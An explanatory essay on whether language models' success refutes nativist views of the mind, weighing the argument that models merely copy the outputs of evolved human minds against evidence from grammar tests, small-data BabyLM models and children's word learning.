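# Whether language models learn from the outputs of evolved minds rather than from the world

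## What is being disputed?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model starts as a network of random numbers and improves by repeatedly predicting text from an enormous collection of human writing. Its developers do not program in rules of grammar or lists of facts about objects and people. The finished model can translate, explain a theorem, follow a story and hold a conversation.

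This result bears on an old disagreement about the human mind. Some psychologists and linguists hold that people can do such things only because evolution gave them specialized mental equipment. A learning method without that equipment now does many of them, and several researchers have concluded that the equipment was never necessary. Others answer that the method learned from text written by people who had the equipment.

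An adaptation is a trait that evolved by natural selection because it solved a recurrent problem of survival or reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, give the example of a structure in the frog's retina that responds to moving bugs. The structure can be simple because insects share features that most other objects lack. Their psychological example is the Westermarck effect, a lack of sexual interest between people who lived together as small children. Those people are usually siblings, so the effect prevents inbreeding. It also appears between unrelated people who grew up in the same kibbutz nursery, which suggests that the mechanism responds to living together and cannot detect kinship itself.

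Nativism is the view that a given ability depends on innate structure specific to its subject matter. Grammar is the standard example. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?", and a child who hears many such pairs might conclude that the first "is" moves to the front. That rule fails for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where the second "is" has to move. Speakers end up with the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, not word order. Noam Chomsky and the linguists who followed him argued that what children hear does not provide enough evidence to determine the correct rule, so some knowledge of grammatical structure must be inborn. They call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2022) describes it as applying when learners "systematically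 make inductive leaps" that the linguistic evidence does not warrant.

Empiricism is the opposing view, that people can learn a given ability from experience by general methods. For example, *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a general-purpose vision model that came to specialise in recognising faces through training on a natural mixture of faces and objects. A nativist might suppose that such specialisation is inborn. Both views concern one ability at a time, so a person can be a nativist about grammar and an empiricist about chess.

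A general learner is a learning system with no built-in knowledge of particular subjects such as grammar, objects or social exchange. The usual example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Some researchers reject the label. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) finds no obvious sense in which language models are general learners of language, and points out that different parts of a large network may handle different tasks. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, accept that every learner finds some patterns easier than others, but they keep the label. They reply that if any dependence on a network's design made a learner specialised, all learners would be specialised and the word would distinguish nothing. Cognitive scientists ordinarily call a learner general if its tendencies do not confine it to one subject.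 That seems the right sense here, since nativists claim much more than that learners have tendencies.

### The claim from 1992

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, made the nativist case for the mind as a whole. They argued that natural selection gave people many mechanisms for particular problems, such as choosing a mate, learning a language, dealing with relatives and cooperating. They accepted that general methods, such as associating one thing with another, exist and are useful, but claimed that a mind with nothing else could not do what people do. Without rules specific to its subjects, they wrote, a mechanism "could not solve any biological problem of routine complexity" in the time available, and usually could not solve it at all. They applied this claim to artificial systems as well as to organisms, so a machine can count as evidence against it.

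They also proposed a test for such claims, which they called the solvability criterion. A proposed design for part of the mind must be able to produce the behaviour that people show, using only the inputs actually available. Suppose somebody proposes that children learn grammar by operant conditioning, that is, through reward and punishment. To apply the criterion, one describes what children hear and what happens when they speak, specifies what counts as success (here, grammatical sentences), and works out what conditioning would produce from that input. If it could never produce grammatical sentences, the theory is wrong, and so is every variant with the same defect.

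Language suited the test well because speakers can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. Tooby and Cosmides remark that nobody had a comparably clear definition of human performance in "marriage" or "politics". A design that passes the test is still only a candidate, since a quite different design might pass too.

In 1992 the criterion seemed to favour the nativists, who could point to neural networks that had failed to master even the past tense of English verbs. Today's networks routinely produce grammatical English, so they meet the criterion's requirement for behaviour. Whether they meet its requirement for inputs is harder to judge, because that depends on what they learn from.

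### How a model learns from one sentence

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Suppose the collection contains the sentence "The cat is on the mat."

A program first splits the sentence into tokens, the units the model handles. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, mention that GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". In the cat sentence, each word can be one token and the full stop another.

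The model then receives the opening, "The cat is on the", and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probabilities add up to one. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, an untrained model gives each of them something near 1/50,000. A partly trained model might give 0.15 to "floor", 0.10 to "mat" and 0.08 to "roof", and spread the rest over everything else. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

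Next comes the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was:

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

The actual next token is "mat", so the partly trained model has a loss of −ln(0.10), or about 2.30, where ln is the natural logarithm. The untrained model has a loss of about 10.8. A model that gave "mat" a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

The last step changes the model. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in the network, and large models have billions of them. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight went up very slightly, and then moves the weight a small distance in whichever direction lowers the loss:

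new weight = old weight − step size × (rate of change of the loss with respect to that weight)

If "mat" afterwards gets a probability of 0.12, the loss has fallen from 2.30 to about 2.12. A single token can shift nearly all the weights. The network also makes a prediction at every other position in the sentence ("The cat" should lead to "is", for example), and training repeats the procedure over billions of steps. Nothing in the procedure specifies nouns or verbs, but a network that keeps track of them will predict better, so the updates tend to favour weights that do.

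The training procedure also doesn't check where the cat is. The loss depends only on the word the writer used, "mat", even though "floor" might have been a true way to finish the sentence.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining, makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that is rewarded. The reward can be, for example, a high score from a second model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. This adds a training target other than the next word that somebody wrote.

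### What a working model can prove

One argument against nativism is an existence proof, a demonstration that something is possible. Nativists claim that no general learner could acquire a certain ability from experience. The argument is that a language model is a general learner and has acquired the ability from text, so the nativist claim is false.

Researchers were making versions of this argument well before ChatGPT. Baroni's *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) quotes several of them, including Chowdhury and Zamparelli (2018), who reasoned that if a network trained on raw text could reproduce people's fine-grained intuitions about sentences, exposure to language should in principle be enough to acquire syntax.

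The most combative version is in Piantadosi's *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024). Linguists in Chomsky's tradition had proposed innate principles, such as limits on which pronouns can refer to which nouns and where question words can move. Engineers built none of these into language models, yet the models handle the relevant sentences. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to turn the statement "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, and it correctly moved the second "is". A single prompt is weak evidence, because the training text might contain something very similar, but Piantadosi also cites systematic tests. On SyntaxGym, a collection of test sentences covering many grammatical constructions, a variant of the older model GPT-2 scored nearly 90%. Piantadosi concludes that models "essentially lay this issue to rest", referring to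 the poverty of the stimulus.

In an early reply, Rawski and Baumont said that the argument commits a logical error, because it does not follow from a model's behaving as people do that it works as they do. Piantadosi grants the logic but answers that science seldom proceeds by deduction, and that a theory gains support when its predictions come true. Both sides have a point, because the dispute involves two claims. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no general learner can learn grammar, however strange its inner workings, but showing that children learn grammar in the same way requires evidence about children.

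Millière and Buckner separate two nativist claims along similar lines. The strong claim is that no amount of exposure to language is enough to learn its syntax without built-in grammatical knowledge. Fewer linguists hold this view than once did, although it still appears in a popular textbook, and the success of language models makes it hard to defend. The weaker, developmental claim is that the language children encounter is not enough. Large models do not directly contradict that claim, if only because they train on vastly more words than any child hears.

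This is the second half of the solvability criterion again. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, therefore recommend experiments on models that have no significant advantage over a human learner. One method is to remove something from the training text. Suppose a nativist says that children could learn a certain construction only from a type of sentence they almost never hear. The experimenter deletes every such sentence, trains a model on the remaining text and tests it on the construction. If the model succeeds, those sentences were not necessary, and that particular argument for innate knowledge fails.

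The design of the network could also give it an advantage. In *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gabe Dupre raises the possibility that transformers have an unintended bias towards grammatical structure. Engineers did, after all, design them to process language and to pick up connections between words far apart. The evidence so far gives this worry limited support. In a 2018 experiment, networks of an older type were trained to turn statements into questions and learned the wrong rule, one based on word order. In 2025 another team used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and the models learned the correct rule, which is based on structure. Futrell and Mahowald, who describe both results, interpret the second as a case of learning from indirect evidence.

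Dupre's further reservation is that poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments concern what people know about their language, and two systems might produce the same sentences from different knowledge. On this view, a model's output is never enough to answer the nativist, so researchers have to look at its internal representations. That is a fair demand if the question is how humans acquire their grammar, but too strict if the question is whether a general learner can come to speak grammatically at all.

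Futrell and Mahowald conclude that the biases needed for language need not be narrowly linguistic or act as hard limits on what a learner can consider. They think language models show this without ruling out innate biases in human learners. Their moderate verdict fits this evidence better than Piantadosi's.

All of this concerns grammar, which is one item on Tooby and Cosmides's list. Models also write sensibly about jealous husbands, unfair bargains and objects that roll off tables, but the same argument may not carry over to these subjects. Tooby and Cosmides also wrote that when the world does not provide enough information for learning, the missing structure has to come from somewhere else, either from a programmer (for a machine) or from natural selection (for an organism). Human text could be another source, as the AI researchers Sergey Levine and Richard Sutton have each suggested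 in some form.

According to the copying argument, language models gained their abilities by reproducing what evolved minds produced, and those minds already had whatever structure the abilities require. If so, the models' success does not show that general learning could produce the same abilities on its own.

Two questions follow. The first is how much we can infer from a model that learned from human writing about what a general learner could acquire without it. The second is what models inherit besides abilities, and in particular whether they inherit any of the writers' goals.

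## What is the argument that language models copy evolved minds?

### What the world cannot supply

The idea behind the argument is older than language models. In a 1992 passage headed "The Necessity of Frames", Tooby and Cosmides drew a lesson from the artificial intelligence research of the time. Researchers struggled to make computers do things that people find easy, such as seeing or tying shoelaces. Even a program that only moved a few blocks needed a detailed model of blocks and space. Researchers called such built-in knowledge a frame. A frame for physical objects divides a scene into empty space and solid things that move as a unit and cannot pass through one another. A person watching football might also use a frame for coalitions, which divides the same scene into two teams with incompatible goals.

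Without a frame, there are too many possibilities to consider. If a creature chooses one of 100 actions every minute, there are 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a trillion after six, and 100⁶⁰ after an hour, which is a 1 followed by 120 zeros. No creature could work out where each sequence leads. Learning has the same problem, because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many hypotheses, and a learner needs a frame to rule most of them out in advance. Tooby and Cosmides argued that the frame cannot come from the world, since a learner needs it before it can learn about the world, so they named only programmers and natural selection as possible sources.

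Tooby and Cosmides also argued that a theory that explains a skill by imitation still has to explain how the people worth imitating got correct information. "If the blind lead the blind," they wrote, "there is no advantage to imitation." They called the idea that people simply pick up what they need from one another a shell game, because it moves the question from one person to another without answering it.

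A language model is like the imitator. It has no evolutionary history and nobody programmed frames into it, so on the 1992 account it should have been unable to narrow down the possibilities. But human text gave it a third source of frames, because the people who wrote the text had already divided the world into objects, teams, relatives and promises.

The Westermarck effect shows how this could work. Tooby and Cosmides argued that nobody could learn from personal experience to avoid inbreeding, because one person cannot observe how a rule for choosing mates affects reproduction over many generations. Natural selection could produce the aversion because it acts on those effects over generations. A language model doesn't need to go through selection or observe its results, because novels, advice columns and legal codes contain plenty of evidence that people find sex between siblings disgusting.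 A model that predicts such text well will reflect that disgust in what it writes.

Text also removes a second difficulty. A learner has to tell success from failure, and Tooby and Cosmides pointed out that no single signal works for every task, since judging distance well has nothing in common with eating well. Pretraining still uses only one signal, which is whether the model predicted the writer's next word. This works for both recipes and apologies because the writers had already applied a different standard to each.

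Adding this third source of frames weakens the nativist argument somewhat. Tooby and Cosmides wrote that the essential frames must be in a learner's architecture from the start. A transformer starts with random weights, so any frames it ends up with came from its data. Either they were wrong about this, or text does not count as "the world" in their sense. The second reading is reasonable, since a sentence about a football match already divides the players into teams, unlike the light entering a camera. Even on that reading, a learner can get frames from other minds without having them first, a possibility that the 1992 passage leaves out.

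### The premises

The copying argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote.
2. Those people already had the abilities in dispute and used them in writing.
3. If the abilities depend on innate structure, then the text is partly a product of that structure.
4. Models gained the abilities by reproducing patterns that the writers' abilities had left in the text.
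5. Therefore, the models' success does not show that general learning could produce the abilities without help from minds that already had them.

Premise 1 is true, with small qualifications. Some training text comes from machines, and developers add other kinds of training after pretraining, though much of that also depends on people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues mention the tens of thousands of workers who rate models' answers in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025).

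Premise 2 is true of everyday abilities such as speaking grammatically, bargaining or working out why a friend is upset. It would be false of anything a model can do that no writer can.

Premise 3 is hard to deny because it is conditional. For example, the political scientist Henry Farrell's essay *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025) describes a school of thought, associated with the anthropologist Dan Sperber, which holds that stories spread when they suit specialized mechanisms in people's minds. One such mechanism detects agents, such as predators and enemies, and is so sensitive that people see faces in clouds and explain lightning by an angry god. If that is right, the training text is full of gods partly because its writers had an evolved agent detector. A model could write convincingly about a thunder god without having an agent detector itself.

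Nativists and empiricists disagree about whether people have such mechanisms, and the argument does not depend on which side is right. Assuming that the abilities are innate would mean assuming what nativists are trying to prove.

That leaves premise 4, the most contested of the four. Whether it is true depends on what counts as reproducing a pattern, or copying.

### Three meanings of "copy"

Suppose a model completes "27 + 48 =" with "75". It might be repeating an answer it memorized from its training text. If so, it should fail on sums that nobody has written down.

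It might instead be reproducing what people do with a sum. A model that copied in this sense could handle new sums, but it would also make people's mistakes. One common slip is forgetting to carry the one, which gives 65. Imagine that nine writers in ten put 75 and the tenth puts 65. The model gets the lowest average loss by matching those proportions:

average loss = −0.9 × ln(0.9) − 0.1 × ln(0.1) ≈ 0.33

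A model that gave 75 a probability of 0.99 and 65 a probability of 0.01 would be more reliable at arithmetic, but its average loss would be higher, at about 0.47. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that the fitting procedure is designed to reproduce the distribution of text in the training collection.

The last possibility is that the model learned the rule for addition from worked examples. The rule doesn't depend on who wrote the examples, and it gives the right answer even for sums that nobody has tried. A model that had learned it might still answer 65 now and then, because pretraining favours correctly predicting what careless writers will write, including their mistakes. So it can be hard to tell from a few answers which kind of copying has taken place.

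Language models must do more than repeat wording. Shalizi describes how they smooth their estimates, treating different-looking passages as similar and giving them similar continuations. That is why a model responds sensibly to a prompt that appears nowhere in its training text. Shalizi is not promoting the technology, which he compares to a library card catalogue.

The copying argument is most persuasive when "copy" means reproducing what people do with an input, but it sounds much weaker when the model has learned a rule. For example, a pupil who learns addition from a textbook can add, and hardly anyone would say she had merely copied the author.

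But the conclusion still holds in that case, because learning a rule from good examples is easier than discovering it. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) make this point about number words in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*. Few people, if any, could invent words for exact quantities, but people learn the words readily once they exist. Those who lack them struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even if they live in a society that counts. By the same reasoning, a model that learned to count from text has not shown that it could have invented counting. Premise 4 therefore only has to be that the text contained examples of people already using the ability, which is hard to deny for everyday abilities.

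### Levine, Sutton and Gopnik on imitation

Sergey Levine, an AI researcher at Berkeley, makes this argument in his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (June 2025). The title refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of things. Levine begins with how scientists judge theories. They take Hooke's law to be the right law for springs because it is simple and predicts their movement well. One might similarly reason that if a simple algorithm produces much of what the mind can do, the mind probably uses a similar algorithm.

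Levine thinks models might instead have gained their abilities "by observing the human mind and copying its function". He describes training as "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". This would explain why models that learn to predict video had not achieved similar results. The contrast also surprised the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years.

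Levine is not defending nativism, although this appears to support it. He supposes that people acquire their picture of the physical world through experience. In his account, language models skipped the learning algorithm people use to do this and copied the result, whose content need not have come from evolution.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, is harsher about imitation. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that language models have no world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how things outside it behave. He says they are "mimicking things that have a model of the world: people". In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objects that a system couldn't predict trillions of words of text without building a world model.

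Sutton also denies that imitation is a basic way of learning in nature. Babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of the right movements. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say "Paris". Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, added that copying another speaker's movements exactly would produce the wrong sound, since no two people have the same mouth and vocal cords.

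Patel offered a counterexample from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting and preparing a seal in the Arctic takes so many steps that no individual could work them all out, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed with the example, but he regards imitation as a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. If he is right, language models have acquired that addition without the more basic abilities it builds on.

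Sutton is still not an ally of nativism, because he expects general learning to succeed and Tooby and Cosmides do not. His famous 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into systems, and that general methods that improve with more computing power keep outperforming those systems. Language models use enormous amounts of computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and he told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He objects to knowledge that engineers add to machines, so he could consistently accept that evolution gave animals some knowledge in advance, and he has said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

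The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik adapts an old folk tale to describe models. In the tale, travellers promise villagers a soup made from stones, then persuade them to contribute the vegetables. In Gopnik's version, which the blogger lmorchard quotes in *Involuntary Stone Soup AI* (2025), technology executives promise to make intelligence from a few algorithms, then say it will be even better if people add some text and pictures. Gopnik tells the story again in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).

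She has developed this into a general account with Farrell, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They classify language models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print or markets, that lets people use information other people have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are "not really the key to the models' success".

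That last claim seems too strong. The stones in the folk tale do nothing, whereas Lupyan and colleagues credit much of the recent progress to the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets a model make better use of context. Shalizi himself would like someone to test the claim properly by giving a quite different method, such as one based on Lempel-Ziv data compression, the same resources as a language model. He accepts that it might do worse. If it did equally well, the stone soup story would be much more plausible.

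Gopnik is mainly interested in what imitation leaves out. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) call models "efficient imitation engines" and compare them with children at designing new tools and discovering unfamiliar causal relationships. Their findings suggested that machines may need more than text and images to do what a child can do, though the models they tested are now old. Gopnik does not attribute the difference to innate knowledge. According to the introduction to her interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she considers nature versus nurture the wrong framework entirely.

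All three therefore agree that models imitate people, but they differ on what people had that was worth imitating. Levine attributes it to a learning algorithm that nobody has yet identified. Sutton attributes it to trial and error, and Gopnik emphasizes exploration, especially by children. Farrell and colleagues write, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," which is close to Tooby and Cosmides's point about the blind leading the blind. Only Tooby and Cosmides trace the original supply of things worth imitating mainly to natural selection. Levine and Sutton support the claim that models copy minds, but not the claim that those minds needed specialized innate structure.

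### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Suppose a pupil copies a classmate's homework and gets full marks. The marks do not show whether she could have solved the problems alone.

The copying argument has a weak conclusion and a strong one, which are easy to confuse. The weak conclusion is that the success of language models does not refute nativism. The strong conclusion is that a general learner could not have acquired the models' abilities without text from minds that already had them.

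The premises support the weak conclusion. One way to see this is to ask how much a model's success should change anyone's opinion:

new odds on nativism = old odds × (probability of success if nativism is true ÷ probability of success if it is false)

Imagine that nativism about bargaining gives a general learner only a 10% chance of learning to bargain well, while empiricism gives it a 90% chance. A success should then cut the odds on nativism to a ninth of what they were. But if the learner can take over the ability from text, wherever the writers got it, success might have a 90% chance on both views. The odds then stay the same. (The percentages are only illustrations.)

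A critic could object that nativists are raising their estimate only after language models succeeded. The objection has some merit, because Tooby and Cosmides mocked the "perennial hope" that a new technology, such as neural networks, would rescue empiricism. If that was a forecast, it was a bad one. But in the same chapter they also demanded that a theory of imitation explain where the information originated, so nobody invented that principle to explain away ChatGPT. The success of language models probably counts somewhat against their most sweeping claims about general learners, and much less against nativism about a particular ability.

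The weak conclusion also does not support the strong nativist claim about syntax, that no amount of exposure to sentences is enough to learn it. Sentences always come from speakers, so pointing out that a model's sentences did too does not help that claim. The reply works better for abilities that people supposedly need in order to learn from the world itself, such as recognizing objects or detecting cheats.

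The strong conclusion needs a further premise, that no general learner could find the relevant patterns without human text. The four premises describe only learners that had the text. The 1992 argument about the explosion of possibilities would establish this further premise if it were sound, but whether it is sound was the original question. Models had an easier way to learn the patterns because they had human text, but this does not show that learning them without it is impossible.

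Most modern writers on imitation think an artificial system could learn from the world directly. Sutton is trying to build systems that do. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not, since human brains do it, although they thought in 2025 that existing systems were very far from doing so.

Even if the strong conclusion were true, it would not establish nativism. Lupyan and colleagues predict that a network trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with reasoning by analogy and with sophisticated judgements about what others think. They think these abilities rely on abstractions that people built up in language over many generations, and that human intelligence relies on them too. A general learner that failed without text might therefore be missing something people inherit through their genes, or something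 they learn from each other.

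## Do children not learn from other minds too?

According to the copying argument, the success of language models counts for less because they learned from people, but children learn from people too. All the English a toddler hears comes from people who already speak it, and older children learn manners, stories and arithmetic from others. If copying is enough for a model, it might be enough for a child, who would then need no specialized structure either.

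This objection is strongest for abilities that nobody acquires alone, such as speaking grammatically, and weaker for those that children supposedly have before anyone could teach them, such as seeing a toy as a single solid object.

### How a child works out what people mean

In 1992, many social scientists believed that children simply absorb their culture. Tooby and Cosmides replied that ideas never pass directly from one mind to another. A child hears sounds and watches what people do, and has to infer the ideas behind them. Tooby and Cosmides call this inferential reconstruction. They avoid the word "transmission" because it suggests that the speaker plays the more active part, when the people a child learns from are often just going about their business.

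A mother who points at a cup and says "cup" could mean the handle, the porcelain, the tea inside or that one particular cup. According to research by the psychologist Ellen Markman, children assume that a new word names a whole object and applies to other objects of the same type. Tooby and Cosmides compare children to cryptographers, who can break a code because they already know what kinds of message are likely. The child cannot have learned these assumptions from the local culture, which is still unfamiliar. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that mother and child share them because they belong to the same species.

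The anthropologist Pascal Boyer applied similar reasoning to religion. Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, describe his work among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon, who believe in malevolent, invisible ghosts that pass through solid objects. Fang children have to learn that ghosts exist and are sentient. In Boyer's view, they don't have to learn that ghosts can see or have beliefs and desires, because the mind fills in those details for anything it classifies as sentient. People in California who believe in angels fill in much the same details.

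Tooby and Cosmides say that innate structure and learning from others depend on each other. Boyd and Richerson, who give culture a much larger role in human evolution, agree that ideas "are not poured from one head into another". They also accept that learning from other people requires an innate psychology rich in information.

### A learner that shares none of these assumptions

A language model lets us test this answer. It doesn't belong to the same species as its sources and has never seen a cup, yet it uses the word "cup" correctly and can explain the difference between a cup and its handle.

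A model can do this because its training text contains many clues. "The handle broke off the cup" suggests that the handle is only a part. "She bought six cups" suggests that the word applies to more than one object, and "he spilled tea from the cup" distinguishes the cup from its contents. None of these sentences settles the meaning alone, but the model trains on a huge number of sentences like them.

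The same should be true of the Fang ghosts. A storyteller might never say that ghosts have beliefs but still describe a ghost that searches for someone, gets tricked and comes back angry. To predict such stories well, a model has to treat ghosts like people in some sentences and unlike people in others, for instance when one goes through a wall. Storytellers' unstated assumptions affect which words they use, so a model can learn those assumptions from the text.

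Tooby and Cosmides wrote that reconstruction would be "unsolvable" for a child without specialized mechanisms. That now looks wrong as a claim about learners in general, at least for the parts of meaning that show up in how people use words. It could still be true of children, who learn from far fewer examples. *When Kids Talk to Machines*, an article in Nautilus, draws a related contrast between chatbots, which learn entirely from linguistic data, and children, who "are built to learn from people who use language".

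### The data gap

Estimates of how many words children hear vary, but all are tiny compared with the amount of text used to train language models. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a range of 100,000 to a million words a month, with a rough upper bound of 30 to 40 million by age three. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that several studies suggest children process grammar much as adults do by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words.

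GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on 300 billion tokens, about 6,000 times the five-year-old's total number of words. A token is often shorter than a word, so the true ratio is somewhat smaller. Recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even ten trillion would be 200,000 times the child's total.

Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz, linguists at Stony Brook University, made this gap central to *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, their reply to Piantadosi. They also draw on computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can work out from given evidence and resources. One of its central results is that no procedure can learn every computable pattern from every kind of evidence in a feasible amount of time, so a learner that succeeds with little data must ignore most possible patterns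 from the start. Kodner, Payne and Heinz conclude that if small models ever learn language from only as much data as a child gets, built-in constraints will be the reason, and they suggest that such constraints would amount to a form of Chomsky's universal grammar.

Nativism about grammar requires constraints that are specific to language, but the mathematics shows only that a fast learner needs constraints of some kind. A preference for patterns nested inside other patterns, for example, would help with grammar and might help just as much with planning a meal.

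Word counts also leave out the other information children get. A child hears "ball" while somebody rolls one across the floor, whereas a model gets only the word. The Encyclopedia notes that this should make the child's task easier and the model's success more impressive. But it adds that extra information helps only a learner that can use it, and that a busy scene also gives the child more possible meanings to choose from.

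### Models on a child's ration

Researchers can test the data gap by giving models less text. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited teams to train the best model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains these limits by noting that children need fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically use 1,000 to 10,000 times more.

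The usual test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. A typical pair would be "The keys to the cabinet are lost" and "The keys to the cabinet is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues compared results from the first three rounds and related work:

| Test-taker | Words in training text | BLiMP score |
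|---|---|---|
| Individual adults | – | about 90% |
| GPT-BERT (best model, second round) | 100 million | 86% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| ELC-BERT (first-round winner) | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |

These scores are fairly close to the human one, but they have not risen much. GPT-BERT beat the first winner by one point on 10 million words, and no third-round winner did better than GPT-BERT. Ten times as much text added only five points.

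The fourth round, in 2026, kept both word limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best leaderboard score in any of those three languages on 6 May was 80.75%, on the English test under the 100-million-word limit. It also reports 85.97% for a model trained only on French, on a similar test of Quebec French, so small models can do well outside English too.

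The sentences that nativists care about most are harder for language models. On PoSH-Bench, a test built around constructions from the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate, GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It did barely better than chance at forming questions, the task in the example of the hungry dog. Training on 50 million words did not help. The 2025 models that learned the correct question rule had not trained on child-directed speech.

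The small models also have an advantage that the word limits don't reflect, because the rules now allow them to go through their text ten times. A model with a 100-million-word collection can therefore process a billion words. The organisers defended repetition by arguing that people remember what they hear and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a substantial and unjustified assumption about how children learn grammar.

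Choosing between two sentences is also easier than producing one. Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

Bazin and colleagues seem right to conclude that small models have neither refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor shown that learners need innate grammar. The results support empiricists on ordinary grammar, such as verb agreement, but not on the rarer constructions that nativists base their case on.

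GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. This complicates any comparison with children, since nobody would expect a toddler to learn equally well from an encyclopedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may respond to something these models cannot detect, such as whether the speaker is the person who looks after them. *Baby Scale* (2026) finds some support for the importance of interaction. It trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between six months and three years of age. The models' performance varied widely from child to child, and features of the conversation helped predict it. As the amount of text grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar but less well on meaning and knowledge of the world.

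### Children speed up

The gap could mean that children start with more knowledge, or that they get better at learning. Frank's study examined the second possibility using vocabulary records for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Parents had ticked off the words their children said.

Frank imagines each word as a bucket and each time the child hears it as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child can say the word. If every drop is the same size, learning keeps pace with exposure. If later drops are bigger, the child is getting more out of each word heard. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age like this:

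odds at age t = constant × t^κ

The constant depends on the child and the word. A κ (kappa) of 1 means the drops stay the same size. Frank's estimates for children ran from 10.6 to 13.3. If a one-year-old has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saying a word and κ is 1, doubling the child's age doubles the odds, so the chance at two is only about one in 500. With a κ of 10.6, the odds go up by a factor of 2^10.6, or about 1,550, and the chance at two is about 61%.

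Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from recordings of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed around 1, meaning they learned steadily but did not get better at learning.

Frank offers two explanations for why children's learning speeds up. Their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and they use the language they already know to work out the rest. Neither explanation requires innate knowledge of grammar. Nativists could say that specialized mechanisms mature during those years, but the acceleration alone doesn't favour that explanation. Children also start slowly, and Frank remarks that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it. This slow start shows how little the innate assumptions about cups achieve on their own.

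Two Russian news reports from November 2026 suggest that other kinds of network can come closer to children. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) describes a network trained on audio from a thousand days of infants' surroundings, whose vocabulary grew as fast as real children's. *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026) describes a network whose vocabulary began to grow only once it could return to past input, which the headline compares to sleep. Similar vocabulary growth doesn't prove that a network learns the way children do, but Frank's result may partly reflect GPT-2 and how it trains rather than artificial learners in general.

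### Is pretraining more like evolution?

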